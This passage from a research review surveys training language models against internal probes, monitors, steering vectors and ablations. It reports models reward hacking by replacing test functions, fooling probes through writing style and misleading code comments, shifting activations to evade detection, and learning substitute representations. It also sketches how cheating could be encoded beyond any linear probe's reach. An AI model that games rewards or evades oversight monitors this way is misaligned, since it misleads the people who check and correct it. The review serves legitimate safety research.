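These results are too noisy to support firm conclusions, since each method was run only once, with one random seed. The separate runs gave toxicity rates of 40% without a penalty and 37% with ten probes, while what appear to be the same set-ups gave 38% and 35% in the main experiment. Differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

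The two methods also used different training data. One trained on the model's own replies and the other on toxic comments written by people, so it is unclear from the experiment how much of the gap in toxicity came from the gradient. A fair comparison would apply the same probe to the same answers on the same task, once as a penalty and once as a reward. Toxicity is also visible in the text, so a model has little opportunity to hide it from a reader. It has more opportunity to hide deception, which is what developers would most want to use a probe for.

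## When is good behaviour easier to learn than fooling the probe?

A model can fool a probe by changing the text it writes, even when no gradient passes through the probe. Nanda's condition for training on internals was that fooling the probe should be harder to learn than behaving well. Several groups have used internal signals as rewards and got opposite results, and comparing their experiments shows some of what determines the outcome.

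### Rewarding a model for correcting its own errors

The clearest success is RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), which Prasad and colleagues used to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to invent fewer facts. Checking the model's claims by web search throughout training would have been too expensive. They estimate that checking them with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 steps, compared with about $3,800 for probes.

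They therefore had Gemini check about five million claims before training and fitted four probes to its verdicts. These probes are small networks that combine information from many tokens. One finds the checkable claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. The other two grade the model's attempts to deal with a false claim, either by correcting it or by retracting it. Training then works as follows:

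1. The model writes a long factual answer, typically containing more than 60 claims.
2. The detection probes flag claims that they rate at least 70% likely to be false.
3. In a separate context, the model learns that a grader has doubts about a flagged claim. It decides whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short continuation. It does this 32 times per claim.
4. A frozen copy of the starting model judges whether each continuation is legible and relevant. Illegible ones get a reward of −0.2 and vague ones get 0.
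5. For the rest, the correction or retraction probe computes the reward from the frozen copy's activations. Corrections can earn more, because retractions are easier.
6. The update makes the better-scoring continuations more likely. Prasad and colleagues ran 360 such updates.

The reported 58% reduction in hallucinations on test questions is for the whole system, which keeps using the probes after training and picks the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The starting model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, and the trained model made about 15.8 without help, a fall of 10%. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote lowered the number to about 9.6, a further 35 percentage points, apparently because the model became more careful and stopped building on its earlier errors. The corrections themselves resolved about 2.2 more false claims per answer, the remaining 13 points.

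Much of this did not require training, since the untrained model with the same detection probes and corrections in the text already achieved a roughly 31% reduction. Better evidence that training worked comes from Gemini's grades, which were not part of the reward. With a single attempt per claim, the share of correctly flagged claims that the model properly corrected or retracted rose from 17% to 52%. The number of claims per answer hardly changed, so the model did not achieve this by saying less. However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so its grades and the probes could share the same mistakes.

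The model did learn one unwanted behaviour, which was to abandon almost all the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged. Before training, it had maintained about 37% of them. As a result, each answer lost about one true claim, a loss already included in the 58% figure. The reward rules were at fault because they never rewarded maintaining a claim, even a true one, and the model could exploit this without fooling a probe.

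Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes could still pick the best of 32 attempts when run on the trained model's own activations. The probes worked about as well as they did on the frozen copy. In Goodfire's account of the work, Prasad and colleagues conclude that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". But the experiment could not compare the two, because the probes read a frozen copy during training and changing the trained model's representations earned no reward. The experiment does show that, over 360 steps, better corrections were easier to learn than text that fooled the probes. The paper acknowledges that further optimization might change this.

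### A nearly perfect probe that failed as a reward

A Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), had the opposite result. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target and a program can check any answer exactly. After ordinary reinforcement learning with this checker, a linear probe at the end of the model's written reasoning predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of 0.98.

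Using the probe to choose among 16 answers, without training on its score, raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the entire reward. The score and accuracy moved roughly together for the first 30 steps, but over the full 100 steps the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, the two diverged almost at once.

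In the second run, the model learned to sound methodical. Its answers opened with "Let me analyze this step by step" and included numbered steps and phrases about verification. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven features of this style. Every answer from the model trained on the probe had at least three of them, compared with 15% of answers from the model trained with the checker. Correct answers in the probe's training data had tended to be written in this style, so the probe had apparently learned to recognize the style as well as correctness.

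This is a course project with one tiny model, one task and a single run from each starting point, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The failure is hard to dispute, because the checker measured accuracy exactly and a separate test found an even larger drop. Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that the probe's direction began to influence the model's answers after training, but their evidence is a difference of eight percentage points on about 97 prompts, which could easily be chance.

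*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a similar gap in robotics. In Octo, a model that controls a robot arm, the researchers found sparse-autoencoder features associated with success. They then had the robot choose the actions that scored highest on those features. The scores rose, but the robot succeeded in only one of four simulated episodes, no better than with randomly chosen actions or features. Without any selection, it had succeeded in all four. With so few episodes and no training, the study shows only that a feature associated with success can be a poor guide to action.

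### Penalizing a cheat in programming problems

In RLFR and the Countdown project, the task offered no separate reward for misbehaving. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) studied the harder case in which cheating earns reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate flaw that let the model replace the function that tests its solution. The starting model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it cheated on 79% of test problems.

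They compared two responses to a suspected cheat. A penalty subtracts as many points as a correct solution earns, while screening leaves the flagged answer out of the update. For each response they tried several monitors, with three runs per combination:

- **A probe trained on examples of this cheat.** With a penalty, no run learned to cheat, and each run of about 51,000 answers contained at most three cheating ones. With screening, one run of three learned to cheat.
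- **A language-model judge.** The penalty gave some protection even though the judge was right only about half the time during training. With screening, two runs of three learned to cheat.

Screening did worse because a cheat that goes undetected keeps its full reward, as with the filtered answers in Ward and colleagues' small models. Screening can also remove too many answers. In the failed probe run, the monitor eventually flagged more than half of them, so the few cheats it missed dominated what remained.

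In some of the failed runs, the model appeared to evade the monitor. In one, its answers grew to over 1,000 tokens, far longer than in other runs, and the judge was least accurate on long answers. In the failed probe run, the model wrote more comments in its code, including some that misdescribed the code. With so few runs, Wong and colleagues could not be sure that the model had learned these habits because they fooled the monitors.

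Their November 2026 follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used ten runs per method and 400 steps. This time, in most runs the model learned to cheat despite penalties from a probe or a judge. The main probe was trained to detect deception using unrelated data, and it detected this cheat much less reliably than the earlier one.

A simple calculation explains much of the difference. Passing the tests earns 3 points, honestly or not, and code that runs earns 0.5. A penalty costs 3 points. Let *s* be the share of problems the model can solve honestly, *r* the share of cheats the monitor catches, and *f* the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags. If cheats always pass the tests and honest code always runs, the average rewards are

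cheating: 3.5 − 3r

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f

Honesty pays better if s > (1 − r) + f. In other words, the model must solve a larger share of problems than the monitor's missed cheats and false alarms added together. Wong and colleagues worked through one case, a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. With a 35% solve rate, cheating earned 0.8 and honest work about 1.25. Applying the same calculation to the accuracy of their monitors before training gives:

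| Monitor | Cheats caught | False alarms | Solve rate needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on general deception | 51% | 10% | 59% |
| Language-model judge (Qwen3-235B) | 67% | 3.5% | 36% |
| Simulated monitor, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Probe trained on this cheat | 92% | 6% | 14% |

The model initially solved about 20% of the standard problems, and about 35% by the time cheating usually became common. Cheating therefore earned more reward than honest attempts under the deception probe and, narrowly, under the judge. Honest attempts earned more under the probe trained on this cheat, which largely suppressed cheating, though on a somewhat easier set of problems.

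The calculation shows which behaviour the reward favours, but not whether the model will find it. In the 2025 experiments, one simulated monitor was right only 70% of the time, so cheating should have earned more reward than good behaviour. Yet only one penalty run ended with more than 20% cheating, and that run used the monitor that was right 90% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the catch rate stays fixed, but a model that learns to fool the monitor lowers it. In three of the follow-up's runs against the judge, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43% during training. Three other judges not used in training lost 30% to 34% on the same answers, so the model had found weaknesses that the judges shared.

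### Shifts inside the model

The follow-up also tested whether the model fooled the probe through its text or its activations. Wong and colleagues ran the probe twice on the same answers, once on the starting model's activations and once on the trained model's. A lower score from the trained model means its activations have shifted away from what the probe detects. In runs penalized by the deception probe, the trained model's score was lower by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed, and its activations shifted later, once cheating was common.

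A reward based on a probe's score does not directly train the network to change its activations on a fixed text, but they can still shift as a side effect. Suppose the probe flags some cheating answers and misses others. Training makes the missed ones more likely, possibly by weakening the activations that lead to the flagged style of cheating. If the probe reads those activations, it will then give lower scores even to the answers it flagged before. Wong and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation but do not test it.

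The penalty seems to cause the shift. In runs that used the deception probe for screening instead, the activations did not shift, although in some of them the model still learned to cheat through its text. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but came with somewhat larger shifts. With double-weight penalties proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs broke down and the model gave almost only wrong answers.

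Even with the probe trained on this cheat, the activations sometimes shifted. Wong and colleagues built that probe from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the same random seeds, cheating did not take hold and the activations did not shift. With new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the average shift was −0.32, which a developer who looked only at the cheating rate would have missed.

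### A shortcut direction and a lie detector

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) reduced the same kind of cheating without collecting examples of it. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem versus fixing it properly. The average difference in activations between the paired sentences gave them a "shortcut" direction. Their method, Advantage Modification, compares the answers to each problem and reduces the reward of those that score above average on this direction.

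The version that worked best multiplies the reward of such an answer by 1 − α·σ(z), where *z* measures how far its score is above average and σ(z) lies between 0.5 and 1. If α is 1, the multiplier stays positive and a successful cheat still earns some reward, but if α is 2, the multiplier is zero or negative, so the cheat earns nothing or loses points. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut cheating by Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 84% to 25%. As with the penalties above, the method started to work well when cheating no longer earned a reward.

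Without any intervention, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems. In three other small models, Wu and Tang's method reduced cheating from 75–79% to 15–18%. They also tried a penalty from a language-model judge on two models. It did nearly as well, reducing cheating to 32% and 24%, compared with 25% and 15% for their method.

Wu and Tang write that the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but they presumably meant the last token of the answer. At the end of the prompt, the activations are the same for every answer to a problem, so no answer could score above average. They also showed that the shortcut direction stays almost unchanged during training, but they showed this only for models trained without the penalty. The remaining cheats could therefore be ones that the direction no longer detects.

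Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to help label which answer a model should prefer in a dataset of 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. With reinforcement learning, some models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Others became honest when the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. Direct preference optimization, which does not explore new answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic detector accuracies.

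### Which conditions matter

These studies differ in model, task, probe and training method, so comparing them can suggest a cause but not establish one. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed only one condition.

| Condition | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| The model can find an honest solution | Varied directly in two studies of cheating |
| The detector is accurate | Varied directly, with real and simulated detectors |
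| The KL penalty is strong | Varied directly with a lie detector; otherwise inferred |
| Training is short | Mostly inferred |
| The probe tracks the concept and not a correlate | Mostly inferred |

Good behaviour seems easier to learn when the model can already reach an honest solution. When Wong and colleagues varied problem difficulty without a monitor, all runs learned to cheat if the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, compared with 60% of runs if it could solve 49%. Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and the lower they set the limit, the sooner cheating took over. RLFR fits the pattern too. After 60 steps, the model's rate of proper retractions had risen from 13% to 50%, while its rate of successful corrections, which are harder, had fallen slightly. But having an honest solution within reach is not enough, since the Countdown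 model got worse even though it could already solve more than half of its puzzles when training on the probe began.

**Detector accuracy.** Among the simulated monitors, whose errors were random, higher accuracy led to less cheating. For real detectors, accuracy measured before training predicts the outcome much less well, because their errors follow patterns that a model can learn. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real ones that were at least as accurate, and the Countdown probe failed despite being nearly perfect.

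A poor probe can also be useful if it errs towards flagging answers. In a medical task from the follow-up, the reward favoured agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses. The probe had an AUC of only 0.65, but Wong and colleagues set its threshold low enough to catch 75% of bad answers, which meant wrongly flagging 48% of good ones. Combined with screening and easier questions, it reduced this behaviour by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. An earlier workshop abstract had reported that improved designs cut reward hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The November version reports more cautiously that some of these designs returned reward hacking to its level before training.

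Besides the lie-detector experiments, a study without a probe provides direct evidence about the KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applied the penalty only to the model's predictions about the prompt, leaving its answers unrestricted. This kept cheating under 3% on tasks where ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%.

The probe-reward studies fit this pattern only when compared with each other. RLFR used a KL penalty of 0.02, while the Countdown project used 0.001. Under the formula for the optimal policy, an answer that scores 0.01 higher becomes about 1.6 times as likely relative to the alternatives with RLFR's penalty, and about 22,000 times as likely with Countdown's. Neither run reached that optimum. RLFR also replaced its reference model with the current model every 192 steps, which let its model drift further than a fixed reference would have. Still,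 the Countdown model had far more freedom to change in response to tiny differences in the probe's score.

The Countdown run looked safe for about 30 steps, so a short experiment could easily have missed the problem. RLFR ran for 360 steps, but step counts are a poor way to compare studies with different batch sizes and learning rates. In a related test without training, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among as many as 256 attempts by the starting model. As the number of attempts grew, the share of chosen answers that Gemini graded as successful kept rising, from 17% to about 34%. Even this much selection for high scores did not start to favour answers that merely fooled the probes.

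When Wong and colleagues doubled the training on their easiest problems from 400 to 800 steps, cheating hardly changed. That suggests the easier problems did more than delay cheating, but nobody has published a similar test of a successful probe reward.

Whether a probe learned the concept or only a correlate may explain the difference between RLFR and Countdown better than accuracy does. The RLFR correction probe learned from about 490,000 attempted corrections, 73% of which failed to fix the error. To predict Gemini's verdicts, it had to distinguish good corrections from many that probably sounded just as confident. The Countdown probe learned from data in which a methodical style and a correct answer tended to go together, so style alone could raise its score.

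Another experiment in the follow-up shows that a probe for the right concept can still miss many cases. Wong and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for biographies with many details, and the model began to invent details. Their hallucination probe caught 68% of invented details in its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Even with an improved design, the probe reduced the rate of invention by only nine percentage points. RLFR also used probes for invented facts, but it did not give the model extra reward for inventing them.

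Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest training a probe on correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same neutral style, so that the probe can't use style to tell them apart. Rewarding separate copies of the same model, one with that probe and one with an ordinary probe of equal accuracy, would test this condition directly, but they did not try it.

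## Do networks learn around steering and ablation during training?

Preventative steering and concept ablation change the network's activations during training rather than scoring them, as probe penalties and probe rewards do. But the network still has to fit its training data, and it may do so by learning the unwanted trait in a form that the intervention doesn't affect.

### Adding a trait's direction

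Preventative steering starts from a direction for the trait, which its inventors call a persona vector. To find the one for "evil", a developer has the model answer questions under instructions to be evil, then again as a helpful assistant. As with the toxicity direction, the difference between the two sets' average activations gives the vector *v*. During fine-tuning, the training program adds a multiple of it to the activations *h* of every token:

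h → h + εv

The developer removes the vector after training. Since the vector already made the model express the trait, training put less pressure on the weights to produce it.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. They reported that it suppressed traits such as evil and sycophancy (flattering agreement) in models fine-tuned on data that normally induce them, with little loss of general knowledge.

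In a second set of experiments in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. A model can learn such facts individually, or it can become more willing to state things it doesn't know. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy on the facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Steering at every layer during fine-tuning, with ε = 1.25, returned hallucination to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector from the finished model reduced hallucination as much but lowered accuracy to 37%.

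### Removing a concept's direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, works the other way round. Casademunt, Nanda and colleagues introduced it in 2025. If *v* has length 1, the operation during training is

h → h − (h·v)v

The product *h·v* measures how far the activations extend along *v*, and the subtraction reduces that to zero. Later layers then can't read the concept along *v*, and no gradient passes back along it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applied the same formula to an already trained model at all 80 layers, because later layers can write the concept back after an ablation at one layer.

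*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had learned an unwanted behaviour from examples warning against it. Setting a few related sparse-autoencoder features to zero while the finished model wrote left the behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with such features held at zero cut it to 0%. But the further training could have changed the behaviour by itself, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ablation.

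### When the data require the concept

A developer could also leave the activations unchanged and delete the concept's direction from the gradient, as in McGrath's pirate example. In Goodfire's essay, McGrath expects this to fail eventually if the data imply that the model needs the concept.

A small example shows why the data matter. Suppose a network outputs *b* + 0.5*n*, and the training data require an output of 1. The developer has identified *b* as the unwanted concept. Both *b* and *n* start at 0, and gradient descent minimizes the loss (*b* + 0.5*n* − 1)² with a step size of 0.1.

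| Intervention during training | Final b | Final n | Steps until the error is about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.4 | 16 |
| b deleted from the gradient | 0 | 2 | 90 |
| 1 added to b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 added to b | −0.8 | −0.4 | 16 |

Without an intervention, the network relies mostly on *b*, which has twice the effect on the output. Deleting *b* from the gradient makes the network use *n* instead, and it fits the data just as well after 90 steps. Ablating *b* has the same result here, because *b* starts at zero.

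Whether that counts as success depends on what *n* stands for. If every training text is in pirate speech and *b* is the known direction for pirate speech, then *n* has to be another way of producing it, since nothing else would predict the text, and the developer has only delayed the learning. But in Nanda's example of insecure code, *b* is general malice and *n* can be the narrow habit of writing such code, because a model can fit the data with or without general malice.

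*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately uses networks' tendency to learn around ablation. Its method aims to give a model several independent directions for refusing harmful requests. It ablates every refusal direction found so far while the model trains on harmful prompts, which encourages the model to develop a new one, and then repeats the process.

Steering leaves less need for a substitute. Adding 1 to *b* supplies the whole output, so the network learns nothing and both numbers are still zero once the developer removes the addition. The drawback is that the network doesn't learn the narrow habit either. Adding 2 makes the output too large, so training pushes *b* below zero to compensate.

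### How steering and inoculation change the training signal

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in a real model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 malicious answers, using preventative steering at one layer with ε = 2. For comparison, they used inoculation prompting, in which each training example began with one of three instructions to be cruel or malicious. They left these instructions out after training. Another language model scored how evil the trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

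To compare the methods at similar strength, the researchers measured how much each one interfered with learning something harmless. In a separate run, they wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters. They chose settings at which the model still learned to capitalize about half of its letters, compared with 99% without a defence.

They also measured the training signal, the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. Training amplifies the evil trait when the cosine between this signal and the evil direction is positive, and weakens it when the cosine is negative.

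| | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the training signal with the evil direction, at the start | 0.012 | −0.021 | 0.002 |
| Average loss on the malicious answers, at the start | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Evil score after training | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Evil score after training a model that was already evil | 91.4 | about 30 | about 91 |

Steering reversed the signal along the evil vector, while inoculation brought it close to zero. Inoculation also changed the gradient more diffusely. A single direction accounted for 65% of the squared size of steering's change to the gradient, compared with 39% for inoculation. Even steering's main direction was only partly aligned with the evil vector, so reversing the signal along that vector was a small part of steering's total change.

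Grant and colleagues tested whether the sign of the gradient's component along the evil direction matters by altering the gradient directly at every layer for one pass through the data, without steering or inoculation. The evil score was 90.0 when they left the gradient alone, 0.5 when they forced this component to attenuate, and 96.1 when they forced it to amplify. Forced amplification made the model evil even when it trained on harmless answers, though its answers became much less coherent.

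Deleting the component, as in McGrath's warning, had almost no effect, with a score of 89.6. The failure he said would happen eventually had therefore happened within 147 training steps. This doesn't prove that the model found a substitute direction, because training changes activations only through the weights. Weight updates driven by other parts of the gradient or by other tokens can still move the activations along the deleted direction.

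The same deletion weakened steering, raising the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, but the score with inoculation stayed at about 1. Steering therefore works partly by reversing the signal, while inoculation must protect the model in some other way.

### Loss and existing traits

Inoculation and steering protected the model about equally well, but inoculation lowered the loss on the malicious answers and steering raised it. The steering result doesn't fit a common explanation of both methods, that the added vector or prompt accounts for the trait in the data and leaves less for the weights to learn. If that were right, steering should have lowered the loss too.

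The vector's strength explains the difference. By the chain rule, the loss *L* changes with ε as

dL/dε = sum over tokens of (gradient of L at that token's activations · v)

Adding more of the vector lowers the loss as long as fitting the data requires more of the trait. Past that point, the loss rises and the training signal opposes the vector. In the small example, this happens at 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, close to where the signal changed sign.

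This overshoot lets steering remove a trait that a model already has. If the small network starts with *b* at 0.8 and *n* at 0.4, adding 1 to *b* during further training brings both back to zero. Grant and colleagues found a similar effect when they continued training an already evil model on malicious answers. Steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with undefended training, and by 88 points at ε = 9, while none of their sets of inoculation prompts lowered it by more than 1.6. In a model with a milder version of the trait, training with a single fixed prompt lowered the score from 34 to about 26 on average, while steering lowered it to 2.

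Stronger protection also blocked more of the harmless learning. At ε = 3, the model trained on capitalized answers capitalized only about 12% of its letters. A single fixed inoculation prompt nearly eliminated evil but reduced capitals to about 2% of letters.

Steering reversed or reduced the signal in nearly all the other traits and models that Grant and colleagues tested, but the size of the change did not predict how well steering protected the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation reduced the evil score to 0.9, compared with 55.8 for steering. In Qwen2.5-7B, even strong steering against invented facts lowered the score for that trait only from 99 to 86.

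### How much one direction covers

Steering and ablation don't score the model, so they avoid the pressure that makes models exploit a judge's blind spots. But the chosen direction can miss part of a trait. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction for this persona in the finished model cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, so the direction carried about half of the behaviour. Ablating a random direction had no effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reported a similar result for a different behaviour, which fell from 44 to 14 of 100 answers. If ablation during training leaves a similar share of a trait untouched, the task loss can strengthen the remaining part.

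*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that preventative steering often left much of the trait in place. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. Trait scores ranged from 89% to 100% without steering, and from 28% to 95% at the strongest setting, depending on the model and trait. Chen and Arditi had removed all the extra invention in their fact-learning experiment, but they steered every layer and taught the model true facts. Tang and colleagues steered one layer and trained on examples of the trait itself, so their data came closer to requiring it.

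The vectors also affected behaviour they were not meant to change. Steering against hallucination made the models comply less often with harmful requests in a standard test. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, compliance fell from 72% to 4%, although hallucination stayed at 77%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusals, and steering may mostly have counteracted that. Steering against sycophancy had small effects in both directions, and in Llama-3.1-8B it raised compliance on the same test from 8% to 12%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences may be chance.

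### Searching for a substitute inside the model

The most direct search for a substitute comes from *BLOCK-EM*, a method that does use a penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice, which made about 40% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. They identified 20 sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 that controlled the misalignment, and penalized the model for moving them in the harmful direction from their values in a frozen copy. A strong penalty cut misalignment to about 3% but made 12% of answers incoherent. When they also froze the layers after layer 20, misalignment fell by about the same amount with almost no loss of coherence.

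When training continued for several passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced it in several ways:

- Misalignment also returned when they froze all the layers after layer 20, so those layers did not need to learn a way around the penalty.
- Replacing the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model as it wrote its answers eliminated the misalignment. The harmful information was therefore already present at that layer.
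- Repeating their search on the trained model found new features at layer 20 that could control misalignment. When they penalized these along with the original 20 in a new run, misalignment stayed lower.

This is good evidence that the network found a substitute, even though bad financial advice permits broad misalignment but doesn't seem to require it. The narrow solution may have been slightly harder to learn or fitted the data slightly less well, which would leave some training pressure toward the broad one. The result applies most directly to ablation, which also blocks chosen directions without changing the data. Steering should be less vulnerable, because the vector supplies part of what the network needs to fit the data.

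Grant and colleagues' steered model showed no comparable return of the trait. Its evil score rose early and then stayed level through three passes over the data (about 440 steps), while the score with inoculation kept rising slowly. But the protection depends on keeping the vector in place. When they removed it from the trained model and measured the training signal on the same data, the signal's cosine with the evil direction was 0.031, about two and a half times its value before training. Further training on such data without the vector would therefore initially push towards the trait harder than before.

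They also turned off the defences and measured the trained models' activations along the evil direction as the models read malicious answers. Undefended training moved the activations towards evil by 5.7 units and inoculation by 2.2, while steering moved them away by 7.0. By this measure the steered model looked less evil than the original, which scored 0, yet 30% of its own answers scored 50 or more for evil. Something other than a high average along that direction must cause these answers, but the measurement doesn't identify it.

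*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) ablated or weakened the refusal direction in the weights of several models before fine-tuning them. Its subtitle describes the result as "behavioural recovery without weight-edit reversal", which suggests that refusals returned through a different mechanism from the one that had been edited.

### Searching for prompts that bring the trait back

A trait can also survive but appear only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models with inoculation prompts on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler. The models behaved well on standard tests, but prompts resembling the inoculation prompt made them misaligned, even when those prompts were harmless or had the opposite meaning. Training on the models' own answers or on examples with written reasoning reduced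 the problem but did not eliminate it. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, so developers may already need to test for this.

Steering can leave some of the same dependence on context. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with a short system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. When they changed the system prompt at test time, the steered model's evil score fell from 33 to 5 and the inoculated model's from 32 to 1, while the undefended model's fell by only 7 points. A developer who tested only with the new prompt would have missed most of the evil trait that remained.

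But the defences did more than tie the trait to an unfamiliar cue. Models trained with a random vector of the same size kept 98% of the undefended model's evil score, and those trained with random or neutral prompts kept about as much. In a separate comparison on several fine-tuning tasks, putting the inoculation prompt back after training usually revived the trait less in steered models than in inoculated ones. Some of the differences were small, and on one task the two methods performed about equally.

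*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) used gradients to search for prompts that would revive dangerous advice. One method it tested, GRAFT, deletes the parameters meant to hold the trait. In models trained with GRAFT, no prompt the search found produced believable dangerous advice in more than 2.5% of answers. GRAFT had a label for every harmful example in that test, so the result does not show how much of the trait would survive if some labels were missing.

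## Can the trained model still be checked?

Advocates of a ban on training on internals argue that once training has stopped a probe from detecting a problem, nothing further upstream can show whether the problem is gone or just hidden. Those who would allow such training under certain conditions expect that another tool could. Who is right depends on what training did to the activations.

### Four possible outcomes

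Suppose a model represents whether it is cheating in two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the probe used in training reads only *a*. Training could leave the numbers in any of these states:

| What still detects cheating | (a, b) when cheating | (a, b) when honest |
|---|---|---|
| The original probe | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Only a retrained probe | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Only a different kind of tool | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) |

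Prasad and colleagues' reward probes still worked on the trained model, but their method never rewarded the model for moving its activations. When Wehner and Fritz trained a model with one probe in the loss, a retrained probe did slightly better than the original.

In the last row of the table, *a* and *b* have the same sign when the model cheats and opposite signs when it is honest. If the two possible sign combinations for each kind of answer are equally common, every linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5. But *a* times *b* is 1 for every cheating answer and −1 for every honest one, so a small nonlinear probe could separate them perfectly.

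Every available tool might also fail. The model might spread the information over thirty numbers so that only the sign of their product indicates cheating, and someone who knew 29 of them would still learn nothing. Such a code would probably be hard to produce by training, because the later layers would have to learn to decode it. If every tool does fail, the more likely reason is that the right one doesn't exist yet or needs labels that nobody can supply.

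### Where the labels come from

Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples from the trained model. A text classifier can label toxic replies, and a program can check whether a model replaced the function that tests its code. Hidden motives are much harder to label because models with different motives can give identical answers.

Labeling errors can also make a bad probe look excellent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, but human reviewers recognize only 60 of them and label the other 40 honest. If the developer uses these reviewers' labels both to train a new probe and to test it, the probe can miss all 40 and still get an AUC of 1.0, because it only has to rank the 60 recognized answers above everything else.

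Researchers can create examples with known labels by instructing a model to lie or by training one to have a particular motive. But a probe fitted to instructed lies may miss uninstructed ones. Training the model against the probe could make it miss more of them, because the training favours lies that the model represents differently from instructed lies.

### Refitting the probe during training

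In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda thinks that a developer who trains against a fixed probe can probably fit a new one afterward that works. He concedes that refitting the probe during training, for example every 100 steps, would probably make the training more effective, so developers would have a reason to do it despite the risk he sees.

He worries that refitting changes which ways of evading the probe succeed. Moving a concept to any other direction permanently lowers a fixed probe's score, but if the probe is refitted regularly, this works only until the next refit. The score then stays low only if the model stops cheating or represents cheating in a form that no new probe can read.

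The commenter who disagreed described training against a probe as a gamble with three outcomes. The model may improve without moving the concept, move the concept somewhere a new probe can find it, or move it where no probe can. A developer who takes this gamble at the start must think the last outcome unlikely, and the commenter saw no reason not to take it again after the concept had moved once and was still linearly readable.

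Even if the commenter is right about each round, the risk can add up. If every round independently has a 2% chance of putting the concept out of reach, the chance after 50 rounds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. But the 2% might instead express doubt about whether this kind of network can ever stop using linear forms. In that case the answer is the same in every round, and the total risk stays near 2%. So the disagreement is partly about whether each round adds a separate risk or all the rounds depend on the same unknown fact.

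The commenter also suggested updating the probe constantly while still passing gradients through it, which might make the model less likely to move the concept. By Nanda's condition, this could work only if honest behaviour is easier to learn than a representation the probe can't read. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's second search for harmful features slightly supports the commenter, because the same kind of tool still found them, but the search was repeated only once.

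An experiment could settle this question. Researchers would train copies of one model on tasks where a program can identify every cheat, so that the labels stay reliable. Some copies would train against a fixed probe and others against a probe refitted every 100 steps. A control group would train against a refitted probe for an irrelevant concept, to measure ordinary drift. At every refit, the researchers would fit a new linear probe and a new nonlinear one, then test both on held-out answers.

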